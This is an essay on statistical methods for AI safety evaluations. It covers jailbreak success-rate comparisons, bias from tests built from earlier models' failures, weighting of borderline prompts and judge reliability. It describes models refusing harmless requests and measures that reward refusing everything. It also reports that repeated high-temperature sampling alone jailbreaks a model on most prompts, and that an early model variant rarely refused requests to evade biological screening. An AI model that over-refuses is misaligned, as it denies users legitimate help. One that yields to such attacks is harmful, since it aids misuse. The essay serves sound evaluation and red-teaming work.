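More responses reduce random error, but they can't fix a comparison between two different quantities. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence), and they must be valid measurements of those quantities.

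Their main example of a failure of coherence is a published comparison in which a new attack succeeded on 89% of prompts and an established one on 31%. The new attack drew 392 responses to each prompt, using 49 combinations of settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. The established attack got a single response per prompt. With 392 independent tries, even a prompt with a 1% chance of success per try produces at least one success 98% of the time. The two figures therefore measure different things, and the comparison doesn't show that the new attack works better per attempt.

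To find out where the new attack's advantage came from, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same 100 prompts and two Llama 2 chat models. They drew 49 responses to each prompt at each of the 49 combinations of settings. The average success rate of a single response stayed close to 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature.

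The success rates of individual prompts explain this. At low temperatures, many prompts had almost no chance of success. As the temperature rose, the chances spread out. They fell for many prompts, but more and more prompts went from almost no chance to a small one, and a prompt with a small chance on each try is likely to succeed at least once in 49 tries.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. At a low temperature, 20 of 100 prompts always succeed and the other 80 never do, so the success rate is 20% whether each prompt gets one try or 49. At a high temperature, the 20 prompts succeed 60% of the time and the other 80 succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate on one try is still 20%, but with 49 tries, more than 99% of the prompts succeed at least once.

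Repeated sampling can be a strong attack on its own. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified prompts to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on that model with about 50 tries. The studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, anyone who reports a best-of-many score for a new attack should show that it beats plain repetition with the same number of tries.

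A best-of-many score is still the right measure if real attackers can keep trying. The tester then has to give every attack the same number of tries and choose prompts on which attacks succeed about half the time within that number. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that the best single version of an attack can fail on prompts where other versions succeed, so a developer who fixes only the failures that version finds may leave others unfixed. It recommends reporting how success varies across versions of the attack.

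Measurement can fail even when the quantities being compared match. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, attacks on two systems truly succeed 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but it is more likely to label responses harmful on one system, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. This false 14-point gap is larger than the real 12-point gap in the worked example, and collecting more responses would only make it look more certain. People should therefore check a sample of the judge's verdicts separately for each system and attack.

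The prompts may also be invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts about political activities from a published set and found only one where answering would clearly break the relevant policy. They also point out that test authors rarely match the difficulty of prompts across types of harm, so a higher success rate for one type may just mean its prompts were easier. Comparing success rates across types of harm is pointless with threshold-targeted sets, because the tester chose prompts in every category to have success rates near 50%.

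### Differences that matter

A significant result means that chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap, but the gap may still be too small to matter, and a second test may not find it again. Kotawala describes two models that differ by 0.46 percentage points on about 10,000 questions, with a p-value of 0.049. The test has only about half the questions it would need to detect that gap with 80% power. If the true gap is exactly the one observed, a repeat would reach significance only about half the time.

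Prompts near even odds make a difference easier to detect but also make it look bigger. In the worked example, a gap of 12 points on borderline prompts corresponds to 0.6 points on easy ones, or about 64 more unsafe responses per 10,000 requests. Whether that matters depends on what the responses contain and how much the better defense costs. Testers should therefore also report the gap on ordinary requests, measured directly if feasible.

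It helps to decide before the test which differences would be too small to matter. If the whole confidence interval for the difference between two systems lies inside those limits, the tester can call them equivalent for practical purposes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fixes such limits in advance. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference the method finds must be a false alarm.

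Showing equivalence usually takes more data than finding a difference. To have an 80% chance of showing that two equally good defenses are within 0.2 logits of each other, or about 5 percentage points on borderline prompts, a tester needs about 1,700 responses from each. A test with 250 responses from each that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the defenses are equally good. Readers can judge such a result more easily if they know the smallest difference the test could reliably detect. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of how often AI agents leak private information, reports that with 117 cases per condition it had 80% power to detect a difference of 11.7 percentage points. It could easily have missed the effect of a defense that cut leaks by five points.

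## Bias from choosing prompts that earlier models failed

The quickest way to get hard prompts is to collect ones that an existing model failed. Developers already have many of these on file and don't need to calibrate or guess difficulty. But the resulting test will make that model look less safe than it is, partly because some of its failures were due to chance and partly because the prompts concentrate on its particular weaknesses.

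OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around cases in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses," according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The benchmarks consist of conversations that resemble real ones, in several languages and mostly with several turns. They replaced an easier standard set of disallowed requests. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that recent models were close to perfect on that set, so it was no longer useful for detecting small changes.

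### Failures that were partly chance

Suppose model A responds once to each of 1,000 prompts. It has a 64% chance of failing each of 100 difficult prompts and a 4% chance of failing each of the other 900. On average, it fails 64 of the difficult prompts and 36 of the others. A tester makes a new test from these 100 failed prompts, so A's recorded rate of safe responses on it is 0%. If the tester runs A on the new test, it will fail about 41 of the 64 difficult prompts and one or two of the other 36. Its rate of safe responses will rise to about 58%, although the model has not changed.

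Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If q is A's chance of failing a prompt, the prompt enters the set with probability q and then fails again with probability q. The expected failure rate on fresh responses is therefore

average of q² / average of q

If every prompt has the same 10% chance of failing, the failure rate drops from 100% back to 10%. If A always fails some prompts and never fails the rest, the rate stays at 100%. Prompts near the response threshold, where verdicts are least repeatable, are especially prone to this problem. (Picking the prompts with the highest estimated discrimination exaggerates their quality for a similar reason.)

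Stricter selection doesn't solve the problem. If the tester keeps only prompts that A fails three times in a row, nearly all of them will come from the difficult hundred, but A will still fail only about 64% of them on the next try. The set is harder, but the responses used to select it still can't be used to measure A's failure rate.

A developer can easily make this mistake when testing a new version on the old version's recorded failures. In this example, 58% of the failures would appear to be fixed even if the new training had no effect. OpenAI seems to avoid this by rerunning the older models. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, uses comparison scores from the latest versions of earlier models, and the company warns that these may differ slightly from the scores at launch.

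Selecting failures also selects the judge's mistakes. The judge in the earlier example flags 90% of unsafe responses and 2% of safe ones. If a model gives unsafe responses 1% of the time, more than two-thirds of the responses this judge flags are actually safe. Most of these mistakes will disappear on fresh samples if they are random, but if the judge consistently wrongly flags the same kind of response, they will stay in the set and lower the score of any model that responds that way. OpenAI found wrongly flagged responses when it reviewed GPT-5.2's failures on image prompts about self-harm, so it is worth having a person check the failures before they become a test.

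### Equally safe models with different weaknesses

Rerunning the old model doesn't make the comparison fair. Suppose models A and B each fail 100 of the same 1,000 prompts, including 30 that both fail. Suppose also that each model fails the same prompts every time, so chance plays no part.

| Test set | Prompts | A fails | B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the prompts | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| A's failures | 100 | 100% | 30% |
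| B's failures | 100 | 30% | 100% |
| Prompts that either model failed | 170 | 59% | 59% |

The models are equally safe overall, but A fails more than three times as often as B on the set of A's failures. Collecting more of A's failures would only make the false difference more statistically significant. The bias can also reverse a real difference. If B failed 200 of the 1,000 prompts and shared 50 of those failures with A, B would be twice as likely as A to fail overall, but half as likely on the set of A's failures.

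The set also leaves out 70 of B's 100 failures. B's developer could fix every problem the test reveals and still have most of the model's weaknesses to fix.

Real comparisons usually combine chance with lasting differences between models. Suppose B has the same chances of failure as A did in the earlier example (64% on 100 difficult prompts and 4% on the rest), but only 30 of its difficult prompts are also difficult for A. On fresh responses to the prompts that A failed, A fails 42% and B fails 17%. This gap of 25 percentage points is smaller than the 83 points that A's original responses would have given, but it is still entirely false, because the two models have the same failure rate on the full set of prompts.

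The same problem affects converting scores on a hard set into ordinary failure rates. OpenAI tests for gender stereotypes with more than 600 prompts on which GPT-4o-mini showed high rates of bias. The company chose them to be about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the scores by ten. That factor may be right for GPT-4o-mini but wrong for other models. In the table, A fails ten times as often on the prompts chosen from its failures as it does overall, but B fails only three times as often on those prompts as it does overall. Dividing B's 30% by ten would give 3%, when its real failure rate is 10%.

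### How filtering changes the ranking

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured how much the choice of model matters, using 18 language models and four tests of language understanding and common sense. They selected hard questions by adversarial filtering, which removes questions that are easy for a chosen model. Their algorithm takes the model's internal representation of each question and trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the training data. It removes every test question that more than a set share of the classifiers get right, and repeats until few more questions drop out.

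Filtering with stronger models generally made the tests harder. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. But the ranking changed depending on which model did the filtering. Some of this change was noise, because the scores were so close that a few answers could move a model several places.

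Noise doesn't explain the filtering model's own drop in rank. When Phang and colleagues filtered a test with one model and then ranked all 18 models on the remaining items, the filtering model never rose and nearly always fell, typically by several places. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall.

The researchers used one version of the model for filtering and tested another, which they had fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained base. The disadvantage therefore came from weaknesses in the shared base rather than from one version's chance failures. Successive chatbots from one company may share a base or much of their training data, so a set made from one version's failures is probably also harder for closely related versions.

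Something similar happened with ANLI, a test whose questions people wrote to fool a model. In the second and third rounds, that model was RoBERTa-Large. Most models did no better than guessing on these questions, and RoBERTa-Large did markedly worse. A model that lacked the skill would still have been right about a third of the time, so a score well below that is good evidence that choosing questions the model failed lowered its score.

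Filtering with stronger models also left a larger share of questions on which human annotators had disagreed. A refusal test filtered this way could likewise end up with more requests that reasonable reviewers would handle differently. With many such requests, the test would partly measure whether a model agrees with the judge's reading of the policy.

The models in this study were small by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and they classified text or answered multiple-choice questions instead of holding conversations. The effect may be much larger or smaller for refusals. But it occurs because related models tend to fail the same questions, and there is little reason to think chatbots are different.

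*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), which introduced a test of moral judgment, used a milder form of filtering. The researchers trained two small models on five different splits of the data, so that neither model rated questions it had trained on, and used the models' average error to pick the hard questions. They also drew a normal test set from the remaining questions, so readers who suspect that the hard set is unfair to a model can compare the model's rank on both sets.

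### OpenAI's fixed jailbreak prompts

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models wrote the prompts, with instructions to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Astra refused at high rates, while two earlier models, GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused less often. OpenAI says it expected this because the prompts were meant to break earlier models.

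The comparison shows that Astra resists many attacks aimed at its predecessors, which matters because people can reuse old attacks. But it can't show how much safer Astra is in general, because an attack that works on Astra alone would be in the set only by luck. In the same way, the set of A's failures missed 70 of B's.

Because the bias usually favors the newer model, a result in the other direction is stronger evidence. On the Production Benchmarks, OpenAI found that gpt-5-main did significantly worse than the older GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and on sexual exploitation. If GPT-4o's failures helped to shape the set, the real decline may have been larger than the measured one. (OpenAI's researchers judged the failures on sexual exploitation to be low in severity.)

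Astra performed on par with GPT-5.6 Sol or better on the Production Benchmarks. If the set includes prompts that Sol failed, an equally safe successor should score higher than Sol, and a tie would be slightly worrying. But OpenAI was already describing the set in the same words in December 2025. If the set has changed little since then, it probably contains few prompts chosen because Sol failed them, and the comparison is fairer to Sol than it would be to the models from 2025.

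Half of the fixed jailbreak prompts came from a held-out attacker, one that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Astra may have learned in training to recognize the style of a familiar attacker, and the held-out half tests whether its resistance extends to an unfamiliar one. Using a held-out attacker doesn't remove the bias against the older models, because the prompts in both halves were aimed at them.

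Suppose Astra refused 98% of prompts from the familiar attacker and 90% from the held-out one, while an older model refused 60% of each. Astra's eight-point drop would suggest that familiarity explained a small part of its lead. The remaining 30 points could come from real improvement, selection against the older model, or both, and results from the held-out half would not show which.

OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test is a fairer comparison because the attackers adapt their strategy to each model's answers. These attackers were quite different from the ones used in training, and Astra still did better than earlier models. That is better evidence of general progress than results on the fixed set, although the attackers came from earlier red-teaming exercises and their strategies may still work best against older models.

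OpenAI may be relying less on the fixed set. Its October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has sections on challenging prompts and multi-turn jailbreaks but no separate section on fixed ones. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, says that OpenAI adjusted both new models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks decline.

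An outside evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra found a failure that a test built from an earlier model's failures would mostly have missed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a benchmark of requests for help in evading biological screening. With OpenAI's separate safety classifiers turned off, an early variant of the new model rarely refused these requests, unlike earlier pre-release models such as GPT-6 Astra. A test made from GPT-6 Astra's failures would have left out most of the requests that GPT-6 Astra refused, and therefore most of the evidence that the new model was worse at refusing them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI provided an updated variant that refused every request on the benchmark. The variants with full production safeguards had refused them all along.

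### Remedies, from weakest to strongest

Rerunning both the old and new models on the selected prompts, and counting only the fresh responses, removes regression to the mean. This takes little compute because the set is usually small, but it doesn't correct for lasting differences in which prompts each model fails.

Choosing prompts that a varied group of models failed reduces this bias. Suppose a tester takes ten failures from each of ten equally safe models, and any two of the models share 30% of their failures. Each model fails all ten of its own prompts and about 27 of the other 90, or 37% in all. An equally safe model from outside the group fails about 30%. The models in the group therefore look seven percentage points worse than the outside model, whereas a single model that supplied all the prompts would look 70 points worse. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several different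 models for this reason, but they point out that it costs much more and would still favor questions with disputed answers.

A milder method discards only the prompts that every model passes. OpenAI did this with StrongReject, a public jailbreak test, by removing examples on which all its models, back to GPT-4o, were consistently safe. This can't change the order of the models in the group, because the filter removes none of their failures. In the last row of the table, A and B stay level at 59%. But a model added later gets an advantage. If a third model also fails 100 of the original 1,000 prompts, and 40 of those failures are among the discarded prompts, it fails only 60 of the remaining 170, or 35%.

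To compare models A and B, the tester uses only prompts that a third model, C, failed. If C shares 30 of its 100 failures with each of them, A and B both fail 30% of the prompts, and the comparison is fair. C must also not be closely related to A or B. If C is a later version of A and shares 70 failures with it, A fails 70% of the prompts and B still fails 30%. A company comparing its own models may therefore have to collect failures from another company's models.

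**Reporting results by the source of each prompt.** This is the only remedy on the list that lets readers see how much bias remains, and in some cases they can correct for it. B's failure rate on A's failures is the share of all prompts that both models fail, divided by the share that A fails. A's failure rate on B's failures is the same shared part divided by the share that B fails. Dividing one by the other cancels the shared part:

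(B's rate on A's failures) / (A's rate on B's failures) = (B's overall failure rate) / (A's overall failure rate)

In the table, both rates on the left are 30%, so the models are equally safe. In the example where B fails 200 prompts, 50 of which A also fails, B fails 50% of the prompts A failed, and A fails 25% of the prompts B failed. The ratio of these rates is 2, so B fails twice as often overall, even though testing only on A's failures made B look safer.

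The calculation needs fresh responses, and both sets of failures must come from the same kind of requests. It is also imprecise. With 100 prompts from each source and failure rates of 30%, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.65 to 1.5. For jailbreaks, a rough equivalent would be to have the same attackers put equal effort into attacking the old and new models, and to report both models' results separately for each set of prompts.

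## What a test of borderline prompts leaves out

A set of borderline prompts can be fair to every model and still mislead about safety. Models fail on these prompts far more often than in everyday use, and the set may leave out the most dangerous requests. It also concentrates on prompts whose right answer people dispute, and a carelessly chosen scale can make a model that refuses everything look safe.

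### From test scores to failure rates in real use

Suppose 98% of the requests a model receives are ordinary, and it fails 0.1% of them. The other 2% are borderline, and it fails 30% of those. Its overall failure rate is

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 30% = 0.70%

A test with equal numbers of ordinary and borderline prompts would show a failure rate of about 15%, more than 20 times too high.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that error rates on the Production Benchmarks don't represent average traffic, and it also gives estimates for ordinary use. To get them, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final response to each, and used an automatic judge to label the results. The table compares the two kinds of test on sexual content.

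| Share of unsafe responses | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Challenging prompts | 5.6% | 5.2% |
| Simulated ordinary use | 0.05% | 0.07% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better than GPT-5.5 on the challenging prompts and worse in simulated use. The first difference may well be noise. The second passed a lenient significance test, which used a 10% threshold and did not correct for the number of categories. The failure rate on challenging prompts is about 110 times the simulated rate for GPT-5.5 and about 75 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, so no single factor would convert one rate to the other even for these two closely related models.

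*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that simulating deployment generally predicts a model's behavior after release better than traditional evaluations do. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5's deployment and compared the results with the model's real conversations, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer problems. The method needs many real conversations, which outside testers usually don't have.

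### Weighting the results

A tester can recover the overall rate from an unbalanced test by recording each prompt's chance of selection. Suppose the pool in the worked example contains 100,000 logged requests, and the tester draws 500 at random from each group.

| | Ordinary | Borderline |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in the pool | 98,000 | 2,000 |
| Prompts in the test | 500 | 500 |
| Chance of selection | 0.51% | 25% |
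| Requests that each prompt represents | 196 | 4 |
| Expected failures in the test | 0.5 | 150 |
| Estimated failures in the pool | 98 | 600 |

The total is 698 failures in 100,000 requests, or 0.70%. In general, the estimate is

estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

where N is the size of the pool, yᵢ is 1 if the model failed prompt i and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the prompt's chance of selection. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Drawing separately from each group is stratified sampling, and it can be much more precise than drawing 1,000 prompts from the whole pool.

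| How the tester divides 1,000 prompts | Ordinary | Borderline | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole pool | about 980 | about 20 | 0.26 points |
| Evenly | 500 | 500 | 0.14 points |
| Neyman allocation | 772 | 228 | 0.13 points |

Neyman allocation, the most precise way to divide the prompts, gives each group a share proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores. Here, more than three-quarters of the prompts are ordinary, and a rule based on item information would reject nearly all of those. That rule selects prompts that help measure a model's ability, but an overall failure rate depends heavily on the requests that make up most of the traffic.

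Weighting also makes the estimate sensitive to a single failure among the ordinary prompts. With the even split, a test would find an average of only 0.5 such failures. About 61% of tests would find none and would estimate an overall rate of around 0.60%. A single failure on an ordinary prompt would add 0.20 percentage points to the estimate.

### Prompts with no chance of selection

A prompt's weight is 1 divided by its chance of selection, so the weight is undefined for a prompt that could not be selected. This is a problem for most of the selection methods described so far. For example, a tester who ranks a pool by information and keeps the top 500 prompts gives every other prompt a zero chance of selection.

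In the worked example, a test with only borderline prompts would account for 600 failures per 100,000 requests and miss the other 98. If the model failed 2% of ordinary requests instead of 0.1%, the real failure rate would be 2.56%, but the test results would be the same, and no calculation on the selected prompts could reveal the difference.

Testers can address this by adding a random sample of the prompts that the selection rule rejected. Even a small sample is useful. As with the 99% safety requirement, if about 300 random prompts produce no failures, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate among the rejected prompts is at most about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no failures.

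Some requests may be missing from the pool itself. OpenAI's simulation for GPT-5.6 Sol used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models, and it left out conversations that went beyond text. OpenAI sampled evenly from the rest, so its estimates describe that group well, but they could be wrong for everyone else. (The company tests image inputs separately, on another set of difficult prompts.)

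### Active testing

Active testing combines targeted selection with weighting. A surrogate model, which takes little compute to run, predicts which items will be most useful for estimating the tested model's average error. The method then draws items at random, giving the useful ones a higher chance, and weights the results to correct for the uneven chances in the final estimate.

In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to text classification. They gave the surrogate a few labeled examples and didn't retrain it during the test. A model with 7 billion parameters worked well as a surrogate for one with 70 billion. For the same number of labels, the estimates typically had 25% to 50% less error than estimates from random samples.

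A plain average of the selected items would be biased toward the ones the program preferred. Berrada and colleagues therefore multiply the loss on the m-th item drawn (a measure of how wrong the model was) by the weight

vₘ = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1]

Here N is the size of the pool, M is the number of items in the test, and qₘ is the item's chance of being picked at that draw. If every remaining item has the same chance, the weight is 1. For the first of 100 draws from a pool of 1,000, an item with twice the even chance of 1 in 1,000 has a weight of 0.55, and an item with a tenth of the even chance has a weight of 9.1.

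Large weights like the second one can make the estimate very inaccurate. If the surrogate wrongly predicts that the tested model will handle an item easily, the program rarely draws that item, but a failure on it counts many times over. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted this weighting to models that write out their answers, but found that the weighting did no better than random sampling. They blame such mismatches between the surrogate and the tested model.

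Their alternative is a form of stratified sampling. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and the program sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers differ in meaning. The test includes at least one question from each group and takes a larger fraction of the questions from groups with more disagreement. On four general benchmarks, the method matched the precision of random sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels (23% on average).

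The formula favors uncertain questions only mildly. It samples each group at a rate proportional to √(p(1 − p)) + 0.75, where p measures how consistent the surrogate's answers are. The square root is at most 0.5, so apart from rounding and the minimum of one, no group's sampling rate is more than about 1.7 times another's. A stronger preference for borderline prompts would be a poor way to estimate an average.

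Neither study tested refusals. Liu and colleagues used only questions whose answers a program could check, because a judge's errors could hide the errors in the estimate. Ordinary stratified sampling, with prompts grouped by topic and measured difficulty, seems a sensible starting point for a safety test. Estimating the standard error requires at least two prompts from each group.

### Rare failures that do serious harm

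The formula for item information, a²p(1 − p), has no term for the harm a response could do. A request for help with a mass-casualty weapon and a request for a mildly rude joke provide the same information if they have the same discrimination and chance of a safe response. In practice, the weapon request will usually provide much less, because nearly every model refuses it.

Suppose two models each receive 100 plainly dangerous requests and 200 borderline ones:

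| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on 100 plainly dangerous requests | 1 | 0 |
| Failures on 200 borderline requests | 60 | 80 |
| Total harm, if a dangerous failure is 100 times as bad | 160 | 80 |

X does twice as much total harm as Y, but it looks safer on borderline requests alone. The whole difference in harm comes from one response that a set of prompts chosen near the refusal threshold would almost certainly have missed.

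Testers can drop important prompts before they select the borderline ones. For *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected 20,986 questions from tests of factual knowledge and of preferences between responses. They removed 1,685 because every text-generating model gave the same answer. The models got most of these right, and a large share were clear safety cases. Removing them was reasonable for a study of mislabeled questions, but a safety tester who does the same discards the prompts on which a future failure would matter most.

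The solution is to give every model the same full set of mandatory prompts, like the set suggested for adaptive tests. People should choose these prompts for the severity of the possible harm, and the tester should report the results separately instead of averaging them with the rest. A single confirmed failure on this set can be enough to delay a release until someone has investigated it.

Few prompts may be near the refusal threshold, so it is useful to sample each one repeatedly. A tester who collects 60 independent responses to each of 50 prompts has 3,000 responses. If all are safe, the tester can be 95% confident that the average failure rate on those 50 prompts is at most 0.1%. But the result is weak evidence about other dangerous prompts.

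A mandatory set needs more than blunt requests. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra include conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger is typically clear only from the whole conversation. OpenAI also retests the model on jailbreaks found in earlier testing. In its multi-turn jailbreak test, a model gets credit only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt within the attacker's budget. The same rule would suit a mandatory set, since an attacker may need only one success.

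### When people disagree about the right response

Prompts near a model's response threshold are often also near the policy's boundary, where careful people can disagree about what the model should do. OpenAI, for example, generated spoken prompts for its GPT-Live voice models from its safety policies, targeting policy boundaries and difficult cases. Scores on such prompts depend heavily on where the judge places the boundary.

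Judges who make random mistakes shrink the measured difference between two systems. If the judge labels a safe response correctly with probability s and wrongly labels an unsafe one as safe with probability u, then

measured gap = (s − u) × true gap

The table applies this to the two defenses from the power calculations, which respond safely to 56.2% and 43.8% of borderline prompts. The judge mislabels the same share of safe responses as of unsafe ones.

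| Judge's error rate | Measured scores | Measured gap | Responses needed per defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.2% and 43.8% | 12.4 points | 250 |
| 5% | 55.6% and 44.4% | 11.2 points | 310 |
| 20% | 53.7% and 46.3% | 7.5 points | 700 |
| 30% | 52.5% and 47.5% | 5.0 points | 1,580 |

Borderline prompts can still be the better choice for this comparison. On the easy prompts from the same calculations, where the defenses respond safely 99.0% and 98.4% of the time, a judge with a 1% error rate would raise the number of responses needed from about 5,000 to about 9,000. Borderline prompts therefore keep a large advantage even if the judge's error rate on them is 20%.

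That holds only when the mistakes are random and equally common for both defenses. If people label a sample of responses, the tester can estimate s and u and divide the measured gap by their difference. This corrects the size of the gap but doesn't restore the lost power, because the standard error grows by the same factor.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, propose checking a judge's consistency before comparing it with people. They make small changes to the judge's instructions, such as typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms, and fit an item response model to the ratings to separate the effects of wording from real differences in quality. They require that the spread of quality within each rating vary by less than 10% between wordings, and that real differences account for more than 70% of the variation in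 estimated quality. They tried the method on summaries, dialogues and images, so the same limits may not suit safety verdicts. But a judge isn't ready for comparison with human reviewers if a typing error in its instructions changes its verdicts on borderline responses.

### Ambiguous prompts that look difficult

If strong models keep disagreeing with a prompt's label, the two-parameter model can't represent the reason. It has to treat the prompt as very difficult or poorly discriminating. Land and Bikel use a four-parameter model, which adds a floor c and a ceiling d:

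P(match) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A prompt's ceiling is the chance that a model of unlimited ability would match its label. The ceiling is near 1 for a hard but valid prompt, but may be 0.5 for an ambiguous one, because even the best models choose each label half the time.

For example, take an ambiguous prompt with a floor of 0, a ceiling of 0.5, a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of −0.5. Models at abilities −1 and 0 match its label 13% and 37% of the time. A two-parameter curve through those two points has a discrimination of 1.3 and a difficulty of 0.4, which would make the prompt look useful. The curve predicts that a model at ability 2 will match the label 89% of the time, but the true rate is 50%. A tester would find this mistake only by collecting responses from stronger models.

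Land and Bikel test for bad labels by fitting each question twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0. If the second fit is better, stronger models are less likely to agree with the label. Using responses from 114 models, they flagged 874 questions, of which 81% were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% were mislabeled.

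These figures probably make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4 to combine the judgments of several strong models and decide which labels were wrong. Both the test and the check on it could miss an error that strong models share. The method could also miss mislabeled prompts in refusal tests, such as the one about dating apps, because high ability on those tests may mean strictness.

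Active testing tends to pick mislabeled items, just as collecting a model's failures also collects the judge's mistakes. In one of Berrada and colleagues' experiments, on movie-review sentences, the larger surrogate guided the test poorly. The researchers examined the 45 sentences on which the tested model had the largest errors and found that 75% were mislabeled. The problem disappeared after they removed a wider group of 136 high-error sentences, about two-thirds of which were mislabeled.

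Judges can distort the lower end of the curve. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that adding a floor improved the fit on only one of their eight benchmarks, HarmBench, by a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. They think this may be because some items were judged leniently, which would give even unsafe models an occasional score of 1.

The most reliable remedy is to have several people label each borderline prompt independently before testing any model on it. If they disagree, the tester can move the prompt to a separate group of disputed cases. Results on that group may still show, for instance, whose reading of the policy a model follows, but they shouldn't count toward a safety score.

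### Refusing too much and refusing too little

A single scale of safety can also reward the wrong behavior. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three traits in their eight benchmarks (refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm). Together, the three explained 77% of the variation between models, compared with 69% for two factors and 47% for one.

Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01, while strictness and contextual harm correlated at 0.65. Some of the statistical criteria favored two factors instead of three. The researchers consider it a robust conclusion that there are at least two, so the factors' names and exact number are best treated as provisional.

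The clearest pattern is that models that are better at refusing harmful requests tend to be worse at answering harmless ones. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated with abilities on OR-Bench-Hard at between −0.67 and −0.77.

Putting harmful and harmless prompts on one scale can therefore reward models for refusing harmless requests. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a single dimension to all the items, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had strong positive loadings (0.92 and 0.90), and OR-Bench-Hard had a negative one (−0.64). A negative loading acts like a negative discrimination, a. Each response pulls the ability estimate by a(x − p), so when a is negative, correctly answering a harmless request lowers the model's estimated safety and wrongly refusing it raises the estimate, which means that a model that refused everything would get the highest possible result.

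Many programs prevent this by allowing only positive discriminations. The harmless prompts then tend to get discriminations close to zero, so a rule that selects prompts by information leaves them out. A model that refuses everything again looks safe, this time because the test has almost no prompts that would penalize it for refusing.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, found a related split within single benchmarks. It analyzed responses from 100 models to more than 34,000 questions in 16 benchmarks, without using information about what each benchmark was supposed to measure. The analysis found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning. The table shows the absolute value of each benchmark's correlation with each dimension.

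| Benchmark | Safety | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| HarmBench | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| XSTest | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| BBQ (social stereotypes) | 0.06 | 0.85 |

WildJailbreak looks like a nearly pure safety test because 2,000 of its 2,250 prompts are harmful. Those prompts track the safety dimension, while the 250 benign ones lean toward general reasoning. If every prompt counts equally, a model that refuses all of them scores 89%, more than a model that responds correctly to 85% of each kind. XSTest, which is split evenly between harmful and benign prompts, tracks both dimensions.

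Fonseca Rivera and colleagues place over-refusal at the opposite end of strictness, while Ai2 links the benign prompts to reasoning, perhaps because a model has to understand a request well to see that it is harmless. The choice of benchmarks may explain the difference, since Ai2 included six reasoning tests and Fonseca Rivera's team included none, so only Ai2's analysis could easily find a reasoning dimension. Ai2's models also all date from March 2025 or earlier. But both results are good evidence that refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones are different traits.

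Making a model safer doesn't have to make it less helpful. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and is also more helpful on legitimate ones. Its chart plots safety and helpfulness on separate axes, so readers can see both improvements. A combined score could have risen just as much if the model had only become stricter.

Spagliardi and colleagues argue that checking one safety benchmark against another makes little sense, because the benchmarks target different harms instead of one underlying competence. For the same reason, testers should select and calibrate violative and benign prompts separately, and report both error rates. They should also publish the selection rule, since Ai2 warns that someone could use question-level estimates to remove the most informative safety questions and leave a test that an unsafe model would pass.

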